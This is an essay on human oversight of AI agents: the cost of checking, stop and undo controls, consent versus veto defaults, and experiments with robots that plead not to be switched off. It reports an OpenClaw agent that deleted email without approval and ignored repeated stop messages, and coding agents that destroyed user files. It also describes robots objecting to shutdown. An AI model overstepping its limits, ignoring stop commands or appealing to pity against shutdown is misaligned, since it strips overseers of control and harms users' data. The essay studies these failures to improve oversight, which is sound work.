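The highlighted route does not seem to have lowered overreliance by making people reject all of the AI's suggestions, because participants who saw it also chose the correct exit more often overall on large mazes. In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits without an explanation and earning fewer with one. On medium mazes, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, so people evidently notice the effort of checking and will give up credits to avoid it.

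These mazes isolate the effort of checking but leave out most of the other burdens of intervening. A participant who rejected a suggestion lost no progress, annoyed no colleague and had to pick an exit anyway. Every error was also visible in the highlighted route, whereas an agent's description of its own command may be incomplete or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore give good grounds for thinking that people would check more often if checking took less effort, but their results don't show how often an overseer who has found a problem would then stop the agent.

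### What happens when human control is expensive?

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, used a simulation to study the price of supervision itself. In the simulation, either an autonomous agent or a human with AI assistance runs a project, and control can pass between them. Incidents come in clusters, since one error makes others more likely for a while. The human can spend effort on checking, on a scale from 0 to 1, which weakens this chain reaction:

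incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × effect of recent incidents.

Human control costs more per unit of time than agent control, and each change of control adds a fee. A learning algorithm searches for the policy that best balances project quality, risk and cost.

Yan and colleagues then raised the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the share of time the human was in control fell from 76.0% to 13.7%, and the average number of incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20. In runs that began with the human in charge, the average rose from 4.93 to 6.13. The human checked more intensively while in control, but was in control so rarely that total checking fell.

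The increase is proportionally larger without the baseline, which is about 4.8 incidents per run whatever the human does. The remaining incidents follow from earlier ones and are the only kind that checking could prevent. They rose from about 0.25 to 1.4 per run when the agent started in charge, and from about 0.13 to 1.3 when the human did.

The simulation models an overseer who weighs every burden and benefit, and involved no real people. Yan and colleagues did analyse logs from real coding agents, and found that recent incidents helped to predict later ones, but they assumed that checking stops one incident from leading to another, and assumed how burdensome checking is. The simulation is still useful for separating the effects of a heavy burden from those of reluctance. Its overseer lets more incidents happen because preventing them has become too burdensome, not because of timidity or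 inattention. An employer who gives overseers too little time could get the same result from people who are doing their job well.

### Cheaper ways to intervene

Designers have proposed several controls that would make intervening easier, but the evidence that these controls change behaviour is much weaker than the evidence from the mazes. Herrmann argues from examples such as parking a car, while Dhanorkar and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues base their recommendations on interviews and a survey. None of them compared overseers with and without a particular control, so their work can't show whether any of these controls leads people to intervene more often when they should.

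**A stop control within reach.** The simplest proposal is to let overseers stop the agent from wherever they are. Herrmann suggests that designers consider the places from which a person might need to intervene, and make interventions quick to start, finish and reverse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. This shows that intervening is a normal part of the work, but not that a more prominent button would lead people to stop the right actions more often.

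**Pausing and partial correction.** A pause lets the overseer examine a doubtful action without losing the work done so far. A partial correction changes only the part that is wrong. Herrmann suggests that if an automatic parking system is about to roll over the roots of a tree, the driver could take the wheel for a moment or tell the car to turn back earlier this once. Someone supervising an automated warehouse could change the size of a single order without stopping the ordering system.

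Some agents already let users correct work in progress. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version of the open-source agent, which can manage a user's email and calendar, describe a way to do this without waiting for the model to finish its response. The notes don't report how the feature affects users. Corrections also save effort only if the agent follows them, and the developer who kept having to restart had found that agents did not.

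Refusals can fail in a similar way. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach, so that users don't have to keep refusing variations of the same thing. The researchers did not test this design.

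**Checkpoints** can limit how much work is lost when an overseer stops an agent. A checkpoint can be a saved state that the overseer can restore or a point in the task where the agent asks for confirmation. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when a single early error could have forced a restart. The experiment tested real users, but a preference for more checkpoints is not evidence that people catch more errors at them.

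**Undo.** An undo function lowers both the loss from a harmful action and the cost of a needless stop, so its effect on intervention is less obvious. In the example with a $5 stop and a $1,000 loss, an undo function that recovers 90% of the loss cuts it to $100 and raises the threshold for stopping from 0.5% to 5%. A sensible overseer should then approve more actions, including some that turn out to be harmful, so an experiment that counted only refusals would make a good undo function look like a failure.

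People may relax more than the undo function justifies. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. That is reasonable if the backup covers the action, but Claude Code's saved states miss some deletions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it can't. The proposal is promising because their interviews show that people already think about reversibility when they decide, but nobody in the study used such a prompt.

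**Handing control back.** Taking over is less daunting if it doesn't commit the overseer to finishing the job. Herrmann proposes that an intervention should end by itself after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch the automated system back on, and that a clear sign should show when the system has resumed. But the time may run out before the problem has gone away. If there are children behind the car, for example, it would be safer for the system to wait for the overseer's signal, though the overseer would then have to remember to give it.

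The simulation by Yan and colleagues gives some theoretical support for making handovers easy. When they raised the cost of changing control from half to twice its normal level, control changed hands less often, and whoever started in charge tended to stay in charge. The human's share of the time in control rose from 58.1% to 82.5% when the human started in charge, and fell slightly, from 45.4% to 43.0%, when the agent did. Most people who oversee AI agents start with the agent in charge. On these figures, lowering the cost of a handover would matter much less for them than lowering the cost of the time a human spends in control.

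### When the stop command does not work

A control that is easy to use helps little if the agent carries on anyway. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it started deleting messages anyway.

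In the Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Yue's account. She wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, a Mac mini. She called the episode a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the agent on a small test inbox and then trusted it with her real one. By her account, the real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the agent lost her instruction to ask first.

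Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. Yue said it raced through deleting her inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. In both accounts, she repeatedly told the agent to stop and finally had to terminate it from the Mac mini. Screenshots in Willison (2026) show one of the agent's commands, meant to discard everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. They also show that Yue spent part of her effort during the emergency trying to understand the situation, asking the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing.

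Yue noticed the problem, recognised the harm, decided to intervene and acted. Her case resembles the 42 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* in which someone tried to intervene but did not regain control. Stopping the agent seemed to require only a message from her phone, but she had to run to another computer while the deletions continued.

The published accounts explain why the agent forgot to ask for approval, but not why Yue's stop messages failed. The program may not have recognised them as commands. A test version of OpenClaw, numbered for the day after her post, accepted many more ways of telling the agent to stop. The additions included "please stop", "do not do that", phrases with exclamation marks and stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, so the connection is a guess.

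Even in that version, a stop phrase had to be the whole message, so typing "please stop deleting my email" might not have triggered it. A button that ends the program directly does not depend on the overseer's wording or on what the agent remembers, but it has to work from the device she has with her.

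## Do people defer to an agent as they would to a person?

An overseer with a working stop control may still hold back because stopping the agent feels like overruling somebody. This could raise the reluctant overseer's threshold, (c + k)/(sL), in two ways. Guilt or awkwardness would increase k, the social penalty for stopping. If she feels that the agent shares responsibility for the result, this would reduce s, the share of the loss that she feels as her own.

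Some evidence supports the effect on s. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo et al., 2020) links seeing a robot as acting on purpose with a weaker feeling of being in control. The evidence on k comes mostly from experiments where people had to decide whether to switch off a robot.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, interact for about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week of activities with the robot and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies, though participants thought they were testing an algorithm. In one version the robot joked and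 talked about itself, claiming for instance to have eaten a pizza as big as it was, while in the other it was polite and kept to the task.

After the tasks, the experimenter announced through a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and participants could switch off the robot if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was scared, while it stayed silent with the other 42.

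Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who did not. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 43). The robot's earlier manner, sociable or task-focused, had no detectable effect on this choice, with or without the objection.

The objection also slowed down some of the people who did switch the robot off. The table gives their average hesitation.

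| Robot's earlier manner | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Task-focused | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Timing started after the robot had finished speaking, so the longer times don't simply reflect listening. Horstmann and colleagues expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot, but people hesitated longest over the one that had shown no personality before it objected. The researchers suggest that its sudden display of fear was harder to make sense of. However, hesitation in that group varied so much (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds) that a few very slow people may account for much of the average. The times also exclude everyone who left the robot on, presumably the people most affected by the objection.

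The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on for their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by what it said. One man said a good person would not want to make anyone or anything feel afraid.

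None of these people failed as an overseer, because the robot was doing no harm and the experimenter had told them that they could leave it on. Participants did not agree on whether the announcement was a request, and their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"). The experiment gives good evidence that a spoken objection can add to k, but the addition only had to outweigh a very weak reason for pressing the button. Somebody who leaves a harmless robot on out of pity might still stop an agent that was deleting a customer's data.

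### When the instructions are to switch it off

People gave in to the robot less readily in an older experiment with clear instructions. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a table-top robot with a movable face. The researchers told them in writing that they would have to switch the robot off after the game and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the game ended, the robot pleaded to stay on. Its speech slowed to a stop as participants turned the dial to switch it off.

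All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those whose robot had made good suggestions in an agreeable way took an average of 34.5 seconds, compared with 11.8 seconds for those whose robot had made poor suggestions in a disagreeable way. These groups had only 8 and 11 members, and the clock started at the instruction, so the times include any time spent listening. Every version of the robot pleaded, so the experiment can't show what effect the pleading had. The results do suggest that a machine is harder to switch off when it is helpful and pleasant, as developers want AI agents to be.

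A larger study got a different result. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students beforehand to switch Nao off after guiding it across a board of tiles or doing a similar task. When each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third of them (35) did not switch it off at that point.

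The gap between none of 38 and 35 of 106 is too large to be chance, but it may have more to do with what the researchers counted than with how people felt. Őrsi and colleagues counted anyone who told the experimenter that they did not want to switch the robot off or did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured these students that switching it off was safe and would not harm the robot, and all of them then did it. So the 33% includes people who only wanted to check. Bartneck's participants were alone with the robot and had nobody to ask.

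The study also had no silent robot for comparison. Some students may have paused because they had never handled a humanoid robot and worried about breaking it. One told an interviewer they were afraid of ruining it. Checking with somebody is a reasonable response to that worry, but an overseer who stops to check while an agent is deleting files may run out of time.

### Following a guide that has just failed

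Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on deference to a robot, which took place in a building filled with artificial smoke. Researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they would fill in a survey and read an article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled it twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

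In the main experiment of a study run by Paul Robinette, all 26 participants followed a robot that had already failed. While they were in a room with the door closed, smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. They opened the door to find the robot lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. Robinette had expected people to ignore the robot because of its earlier failure.

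In smaller follow-up studies, researchers looked for what would make people stop following the robot. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers guessed that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they raised. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger, and so had little reason to go a different way. They may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. All these explanations would produce the same behaviour, and the experiment's design does not distinguish between them.

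People trust a robot less after it guides them badly, which contradicts the common reading of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, the paper that reports the experiment, as proof that people trust machines blindly. Some of the same researchers tested this in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). They recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot went straight to the exit, within 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Bad guidance cut self-reported trust by 53%, and self-reported trust correlated strongly with whether people used the robot (0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match).

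One reason for the difference may be that people in the maze had time to choose before the round began, with the failure fresh in mind. In the building, they met an alarm, smoke and a pointing robot all at once. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may increase reliance on a faulty robot, partly because frightened people shift responsibility onto it. This is a conjecture, but it fits the idea that deference lowers s.

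*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered virtual-reality replication of a physical evacuation study, found a close match in which exit people chose, how long they took and how far they trusted the robot. This is evidence against the idea that people just behave differently in virtual settings. But a maze on a web page is much less immersive than a matched virtual building, so the maze results could still be unusual.

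Later emergency simulations in real buildings have also found that people often follow robots away from marked exits, even after the robots make obvious mistakes, and more so when the robot looks human. But people don't always follow as completely as they did in 2016. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which a robot led one way while groups of people ran towards another exit, and most participants went with the crowd. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's test in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Other people are evidently a strong influence too, and an overseer working alone with an agent has no crowd to show her that something is wrong.

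In pilot tests for the maze study, the researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except the place where the exit was and then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this kind of failure because people took so long to realise that anything had gone wrong. These participants thought the robot was still looking for the exit, so they were not deferring to a guide they knew was lost.

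### Junior pilots who hint

In aviation, the difference in rank and standing between crew members is called the authority gradient. When it is steep, a junior pilot who sees an error may defer to the captain and only hint at it with a question or a remark. In the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation, the flight engineer of one jet asked during the take-off run whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, and the engineer did not ask again.

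Airlines responded to accidents like this by training junior crew to state a problem plainly, propose an action and repeat themselves if they get no proper answer. The pilot survey by Blajev and Curtis indirectly supports speaking up, since pilots who abandoned a landing were much more likely to recall a prompt, but it doesn't show whether training made anyone speak. A prompt may also be easier to give or remember when the danger is obvious, which could explain part of this difference.

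On paper, an overseer is in the opposite position from the junior pilot, because she outranks the agent and can stop it without anyone's consent. Any authority gradient in the agent's favor would have to come from expertise. A developer supervising an agent in a programming language she doesn't know faces such a gradient, since the agent can write plausible code much faster than she can question it.

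Őrsi and colleagues tested whether formal rank helps people resist a robot's plea. Some students supervised the robot and approved or refused each of its moves. Others worked with it as equals, each controlling the other's moves, and a third group only talked with it. The robot's plea stopped 10 of 35 supervisors (29%), 13 of 38 equals (34%) and 12 of 33 in the group that only talked (36%). With groups this small, the true effect of being a supervisor could range from a large reduction to a moderate increase.

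Rank did seem to affect how quickly people decided. Supervisors were faster to refuse the plea and slower to give in to it, perhaps because giving in was harder to reconcile with their role. Students who felt more tension after the robot spoke were also more likely to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues selected this last result after trying several statistical models, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

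If the gradient comes from expertise, assertiveness training will only help an overseer who already believes the agent is wrong, because someone who has decided it probably knows better has no objection to raise.

### Deference or ordinary trust?

A simpler explanation for many missed interventions is that people trust a system that is usually right, so they can let its errors through even if they don't see it as a person or feel awkward about overruling it.

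Such trust can be perfectly rational, even when it means ignoring one's own doubts. Suppose an overseer gets a feeling that something looks wrong for 90% of harmful actions and 5% of acceptable ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the chance that a suspicious-looking action really is harmful is

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%.

If stopping the action costs $5 and a wrong action loses $1,000, she should refuse when the chance that the action is wrong is above 0.5%, as it is here. If the agent were ten times safer, that chance would fall to about 0.18% and she should allow the action, even though it looks just as wrong to her. To an observer, she would seem to be deferring to the agent.

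To separate deference from trust, researchers have to change an agent's social behaviour without changing how reliable it appears, or the reverse. Horstmann and colleagues changed the social behaviour by having the robot plead with some participants not to switch it off. Participants were randomly assigned, so both groups had dealt with equally competent robots, and a good track record can't explain why those who heard the plea left the robot on far more often. The plea also gave them almost no information about whether switching it off was a mistake. This is the best evidence that deference exists apart from trust.

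Studies of advice point more towards trust. In the maze, people's use of the robot closely followed how well it had performed. Skitka's students showed no preference for a computer over gauges when they could see how reliable each was. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, the robot's earlier failures made no difference, but participants may have been relying on a belief about emergency robots in general. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that people seem to think these systems know more about the world than they really do. That is misplaced trust, and correcting the belief would help more than making people bolder.

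Researchers can also mislead themselves by treating obedience as a measure of trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) question this practice because participants, when asked, typically agree that they complied because they trusted the system. Someone who followed a robot out of politeness or habit may well accept that flattering explanation if an experimenter offers it.

For most approval prompts, deference is probably a minor reason that people fail to stop the agent. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command even though no agent pleaded with them. Deference is more likely to matter when an overseer tries to stop an agent she has been talking to for hours, particularly if it argues back.

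### How should an agent respond to being stopped?

The easiest improvement is for the agent to accept a stop without argument. When the Nao robot stayed silent, 41 of 42 people tried to switch it off, although nobody had told them to. Leaving out appeals to pity loses nothing useful, because an agent's fear of the dark, real or not, doesn't help the overseer judge whether to stop it.

Some objections do contain information she needs. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping it may leave the records in two places. If the agent warns her about this, she learns that c is higher than she thought and might reasonably decide to wait. But she may not be able to check the warning, and the agent keeps working while she tries. For most tasks, it would be sensible for the agent to pause at once and then describe what it has left unfinished. She can let it continue if she finds the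 warning convincing. If pausing is itself dangerous, she would need to know that before the task begins.

Justifications raise a similar problem. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to follow a simulated guide robot if it explained itself, even when the crowd was moving another way. Explanations are useful if the robot knows the way out, but a lost robot could give an equally fluent one, and people persuaded by it would be worse off than with a silent robot. An AI agent can write a plausible reason for every command it proposes. A fair test of such reasons would have to measure how they change approval of both harmful and acceptable proposals.

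Apologies may also work against intervention. *Trust in Human Robot Interaction* describes a 326-person experiment on a guide robot that takes ownership of its mistakes, which the researchers present as a way to limit how much confidence users lose after an error. That may be a good aim for a shop's guide robot, but an overseer whose agent has just deleted the wrong file should lose some confidence in it. If an apology restores her trust without making the next error less likely, she is worse informed than before.

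Designers can also change what a shutdown looks like. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching them, and then to turn it off to prevent overheating. For half the students, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally would, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described the shutdown in terms of death or something close to it. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off. Only three of those 20 described the shutdown negatively, and most said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

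The movement began only after the students had pressed the button, so it can't have affected whether they pressed it, though it might make them readier to press it next time. But students who saw the gentler shutdown also rated the arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive. In Bartneck's experiment, people took longer to switch off the robot that was more intelligent and agreeable, so a pleasant shutdown could lower one social barrier to stopping and raise another. A plain message confirming that a software agent has stopped work would avoid this problem, and would also give the overseer information that Summer Yue badly needed.

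An agent can invite correction by saying how sure it is, but this helps only if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it says it is unsure before 60% of harmful actions and 10% of acceptable ones. The warning is then six times as likely before a harmful action as before an acceptable one. With one harmful action in 1,000 and the same $5 and $1,000 stakes, the required strength of evidence is about 5, so the overseer should refuse every action that comes with the warning. If the agent instead says it is unsure before half of all actions, harmful or not, the ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't help her tell which actions are harmful. She might still refuse more often because of it, but she would be stopping harmful and acceptable actions alike.

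Timing probably also matters. In the smoke experiment, a failure a few minutes earlier did not stop anyone from following the robot, but an obvious error during the emergency made some people question it. A general notice that the agent can make mistakes is like the earlier failure, because the overseer has to remember it and apply it to the command she is reviewing. She has less to remember and work out when a statement about that command appears on the same screen.

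When harmful actions are rare, even a well-calibrated warning will mostly flag acceptable ones. In the example, 1,000 actions would produce about 100 warnings on acceptable actions and 0.6 on harmful ones. An overseer who refused every flagged action would save slightly more than she spent, about $600 against $500. But she would refuse around 167 acceptable actions for every harmful one she stopped, and after the first few dozen she might reasonably start to doubt that the warnings were worth reading.

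## What happens when the overseer does nothing?

When an overseer doesn't answer an agent, because she has stopped reading its messages or has left her desk, the outcome depends on the default. Under consent, the agent proposes an action and waits until she allows it. Under veto, it announces the action and goes ahead, sometimes after a countdown, unless she objects. Suppose the coding agent proposes to delete the folder with the customer's data while she is at lunch. With a 30-second veto, it deletes the folder before she gets back. If it needs her consent, the folder is still there when she returns, but the agent has been idle for an hour.

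Engineers often describe such arrangements with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The table condenses the full version in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2–4 | Offers every option, a short list or a single suggestion |
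| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked (8) or if it chooses to (9) |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. Claude Code's manual mode works at level 5, but a user who answers a prompt with "yes, and don't ask again" moves similar commands to roughly level 7. A single session can therefore have several defaults, and the overseer may not remember which one applies to the next command.

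### When nobody is watching

If the overseer is away, the better default depends on what a delay costs. Let d be the cost of leaving the agent idle until she returns, and let p and L be the chance of harm and the loss, as before. Consent costs d whether or not the action is harmful, while veto loses pL on average. Waiting is better when

p > d/L.

If the delay costs $20 and a harmful action loses $1,000, the agent should wait for consent whenever the chance of harm is above 2%. An undo function that recovers 90% of the loss raises that threshold to 20%. This favours countdowns for reversible actions and consent for irreversible ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* similarly proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, but does not test it.

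In practice, many agent actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files or were open to such misuse. Where they could tell, the damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% never did. An undo function can't help users who don't notice the harm, and the true share of such users is probably higher, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed.

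### When somebody is there to answer

Consent can be less safe than it looks because the person who must approve an action still has to recognise when it is harmful. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the flight computer was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the computer's proposed action, but they often missed the conflict and let the action through, especially under time pressure.

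Pilots were particularly bad at noticing conflicts when the instruction was sound but the computer's way of carrying it out was not. They were most likely to miss these conflicts when the computer did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the computer would do.

Users of coding agents face a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program. If an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components, the command could also read the user's login key and change their system settings. The approval prompt would show only `cargo build`, so a user could read it in full and still approve actions they did not expect.

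The studies that directly compare consent with veto are on drones, and their results are mixed. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise them, Ruff and colleagues found that people supervising up to four drones performed and understood the situation best under consent. A later study by the same team found no significant difference in performance or workload between consent and veto.

When the computer in the later study announced what it was about to do, participants usually carried out the action themselves before the countdown ended. This in effect turned veto back into consent, which the designers had not intended. A follow-up with shorter countdowns again found no difference in performance between veto and consent, but the shorter limits increased workload and made performance worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the participants either did not trust the computer's recommendations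 or were not evaluating them properly. If they were not evaluating them properly, acting early would have given them no protection.

Mitchell's experiment tested a veto with a countdown of up to 30 seconds. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones with one of four kinds of computer support, and in the veto version the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the person objected. The experimenters sometimes cancelled a target partway through, which made firing on it an error. The report's summary says that people made more of these errors under veto, but they made only eight in the whole experiment, and the difference between the four versions could easily be chance (p = 0.878). None of the versions used consent, so the experiment can't show whether veto or consent is safer.

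It does give some idea of how demanding a veto can be. The veto group scored highest overall but answered side messages about as slowly as the group with the least computer support. Mitchell and colleagues think the group had to work hard to keep track of actions it was no longer carrying out itself. With a veto, the overseer doesn't have to approve each action, but she still has to watch, and the agent's timing determines when. The US Army's Patriot missile system often ran at level 6, according to the same report. During the 2003 war in Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

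### Why people leave defaults alone

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. An overseer may therefore feel less responsible for a harmful action under veto, where it goes ahead if she does nothing, than under consent, where she has to approve it. That would lower s in the formula for her threshold, (c + k)/(sL), and make her slower to intervene.

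It is hard to say how much a preference for inaction matters for AI agents. Skitka's students leaned towards stopping the machine, the opposite of what we would expect if that preference were strong. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they had to act to do so. Requiring people to approve a command is evidently not enough to make them feel responsible for it, at least when they have already approved dozens of similar prompts.

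The default effect is people's tendency to end up with whatever option takes effect if they don't choose. They may take it as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort of changing it, or never consider the matter. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a default on professionals supervising an algorithm's proposals. The randomised trial covered 562 patients with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee. The algorithm identified patients who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms and distress.

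In seven clinics, the clinician received a message explaining the proposed palliative care referral and had 48 hours to opt out. Clinicians who opted out were asked to give a reason. If the clinician did nothing, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. In the other eight clinics, patients were referred only if a clinician made the referral. Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients (10.5%). Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the opt-out clinics had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% in the other clinics.

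The clinics differed in more than the default. The message also reminded clinicians that palliative care was an option, and the nurse arranged it. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of all three, and an overseer in a well-designed veto system would encounter a similar combination.

The result only partly applies to AI agents. Most of these referrals were probably worth making, and more than a third of the patients whose clinicians had not opted out did not agree to a visit. An agent's proposal to delete a folder rarely gets a second check like the patient's agreement. Parikh and colleagues report how many referrals clinicians stopped, but not how many they should have stopped. A clinician who didn't reply within 48 hours may have agreed with the referral or may never have opened the message. With a 30-second countdown, an overseer who didn't reply would be much more likely to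 have missed the message.

### Overseers choose their own defaults

Coding agents often ask for permission by default, but many users soon change the setting. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some kinds of shell command (typed instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

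Many of the rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of all users with such a broad rule could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%.

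These figures don't show that half of all users are careless. The 62% includes anybody who clicked "don't ask again" even once, perhaps for a harmless test command. Turning off the checks is also reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, and Anthropic does not say how many of these sessions ran in one. But either setting stays in force after the reason for it has gone. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection so it could delete duplicate files. According to Zhong and colleagues, the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

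In 105 of their 290 reports (36%), Zhong and colleagues identified the user's review of actions as a cause. Actions went ahead under automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how the two can combine. The user had asked it to replace a word in one file, and the prompt showed a dense line of code. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who accepted would have lost the chance to refuse later edits made with that command.

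The reports can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. They also include 83 weaknesses that had not caused any known harm. But they do show that strict settings can backfire. If a sandbox, which limits the files that an agent can reach, keeps blocking legitimate work and prompting users to let it run outside the sandbox, they may turn the sandbox off.

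### Rules that leave the decision for later

If people give in to prompts one at a time, they might do better by deciding in advance what to allow, while they are calm and not trying to finish a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

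One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the actions that a model didn't allow automatically, which included all seven that overstepped. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The table counts only the seven actions that overstepped.

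| Group | Prompts per person, all actions | Approved when asked | Went ahead overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model chose when to ask | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules let the most through in the full sample, as they had among the first 94 participants. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the middle group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

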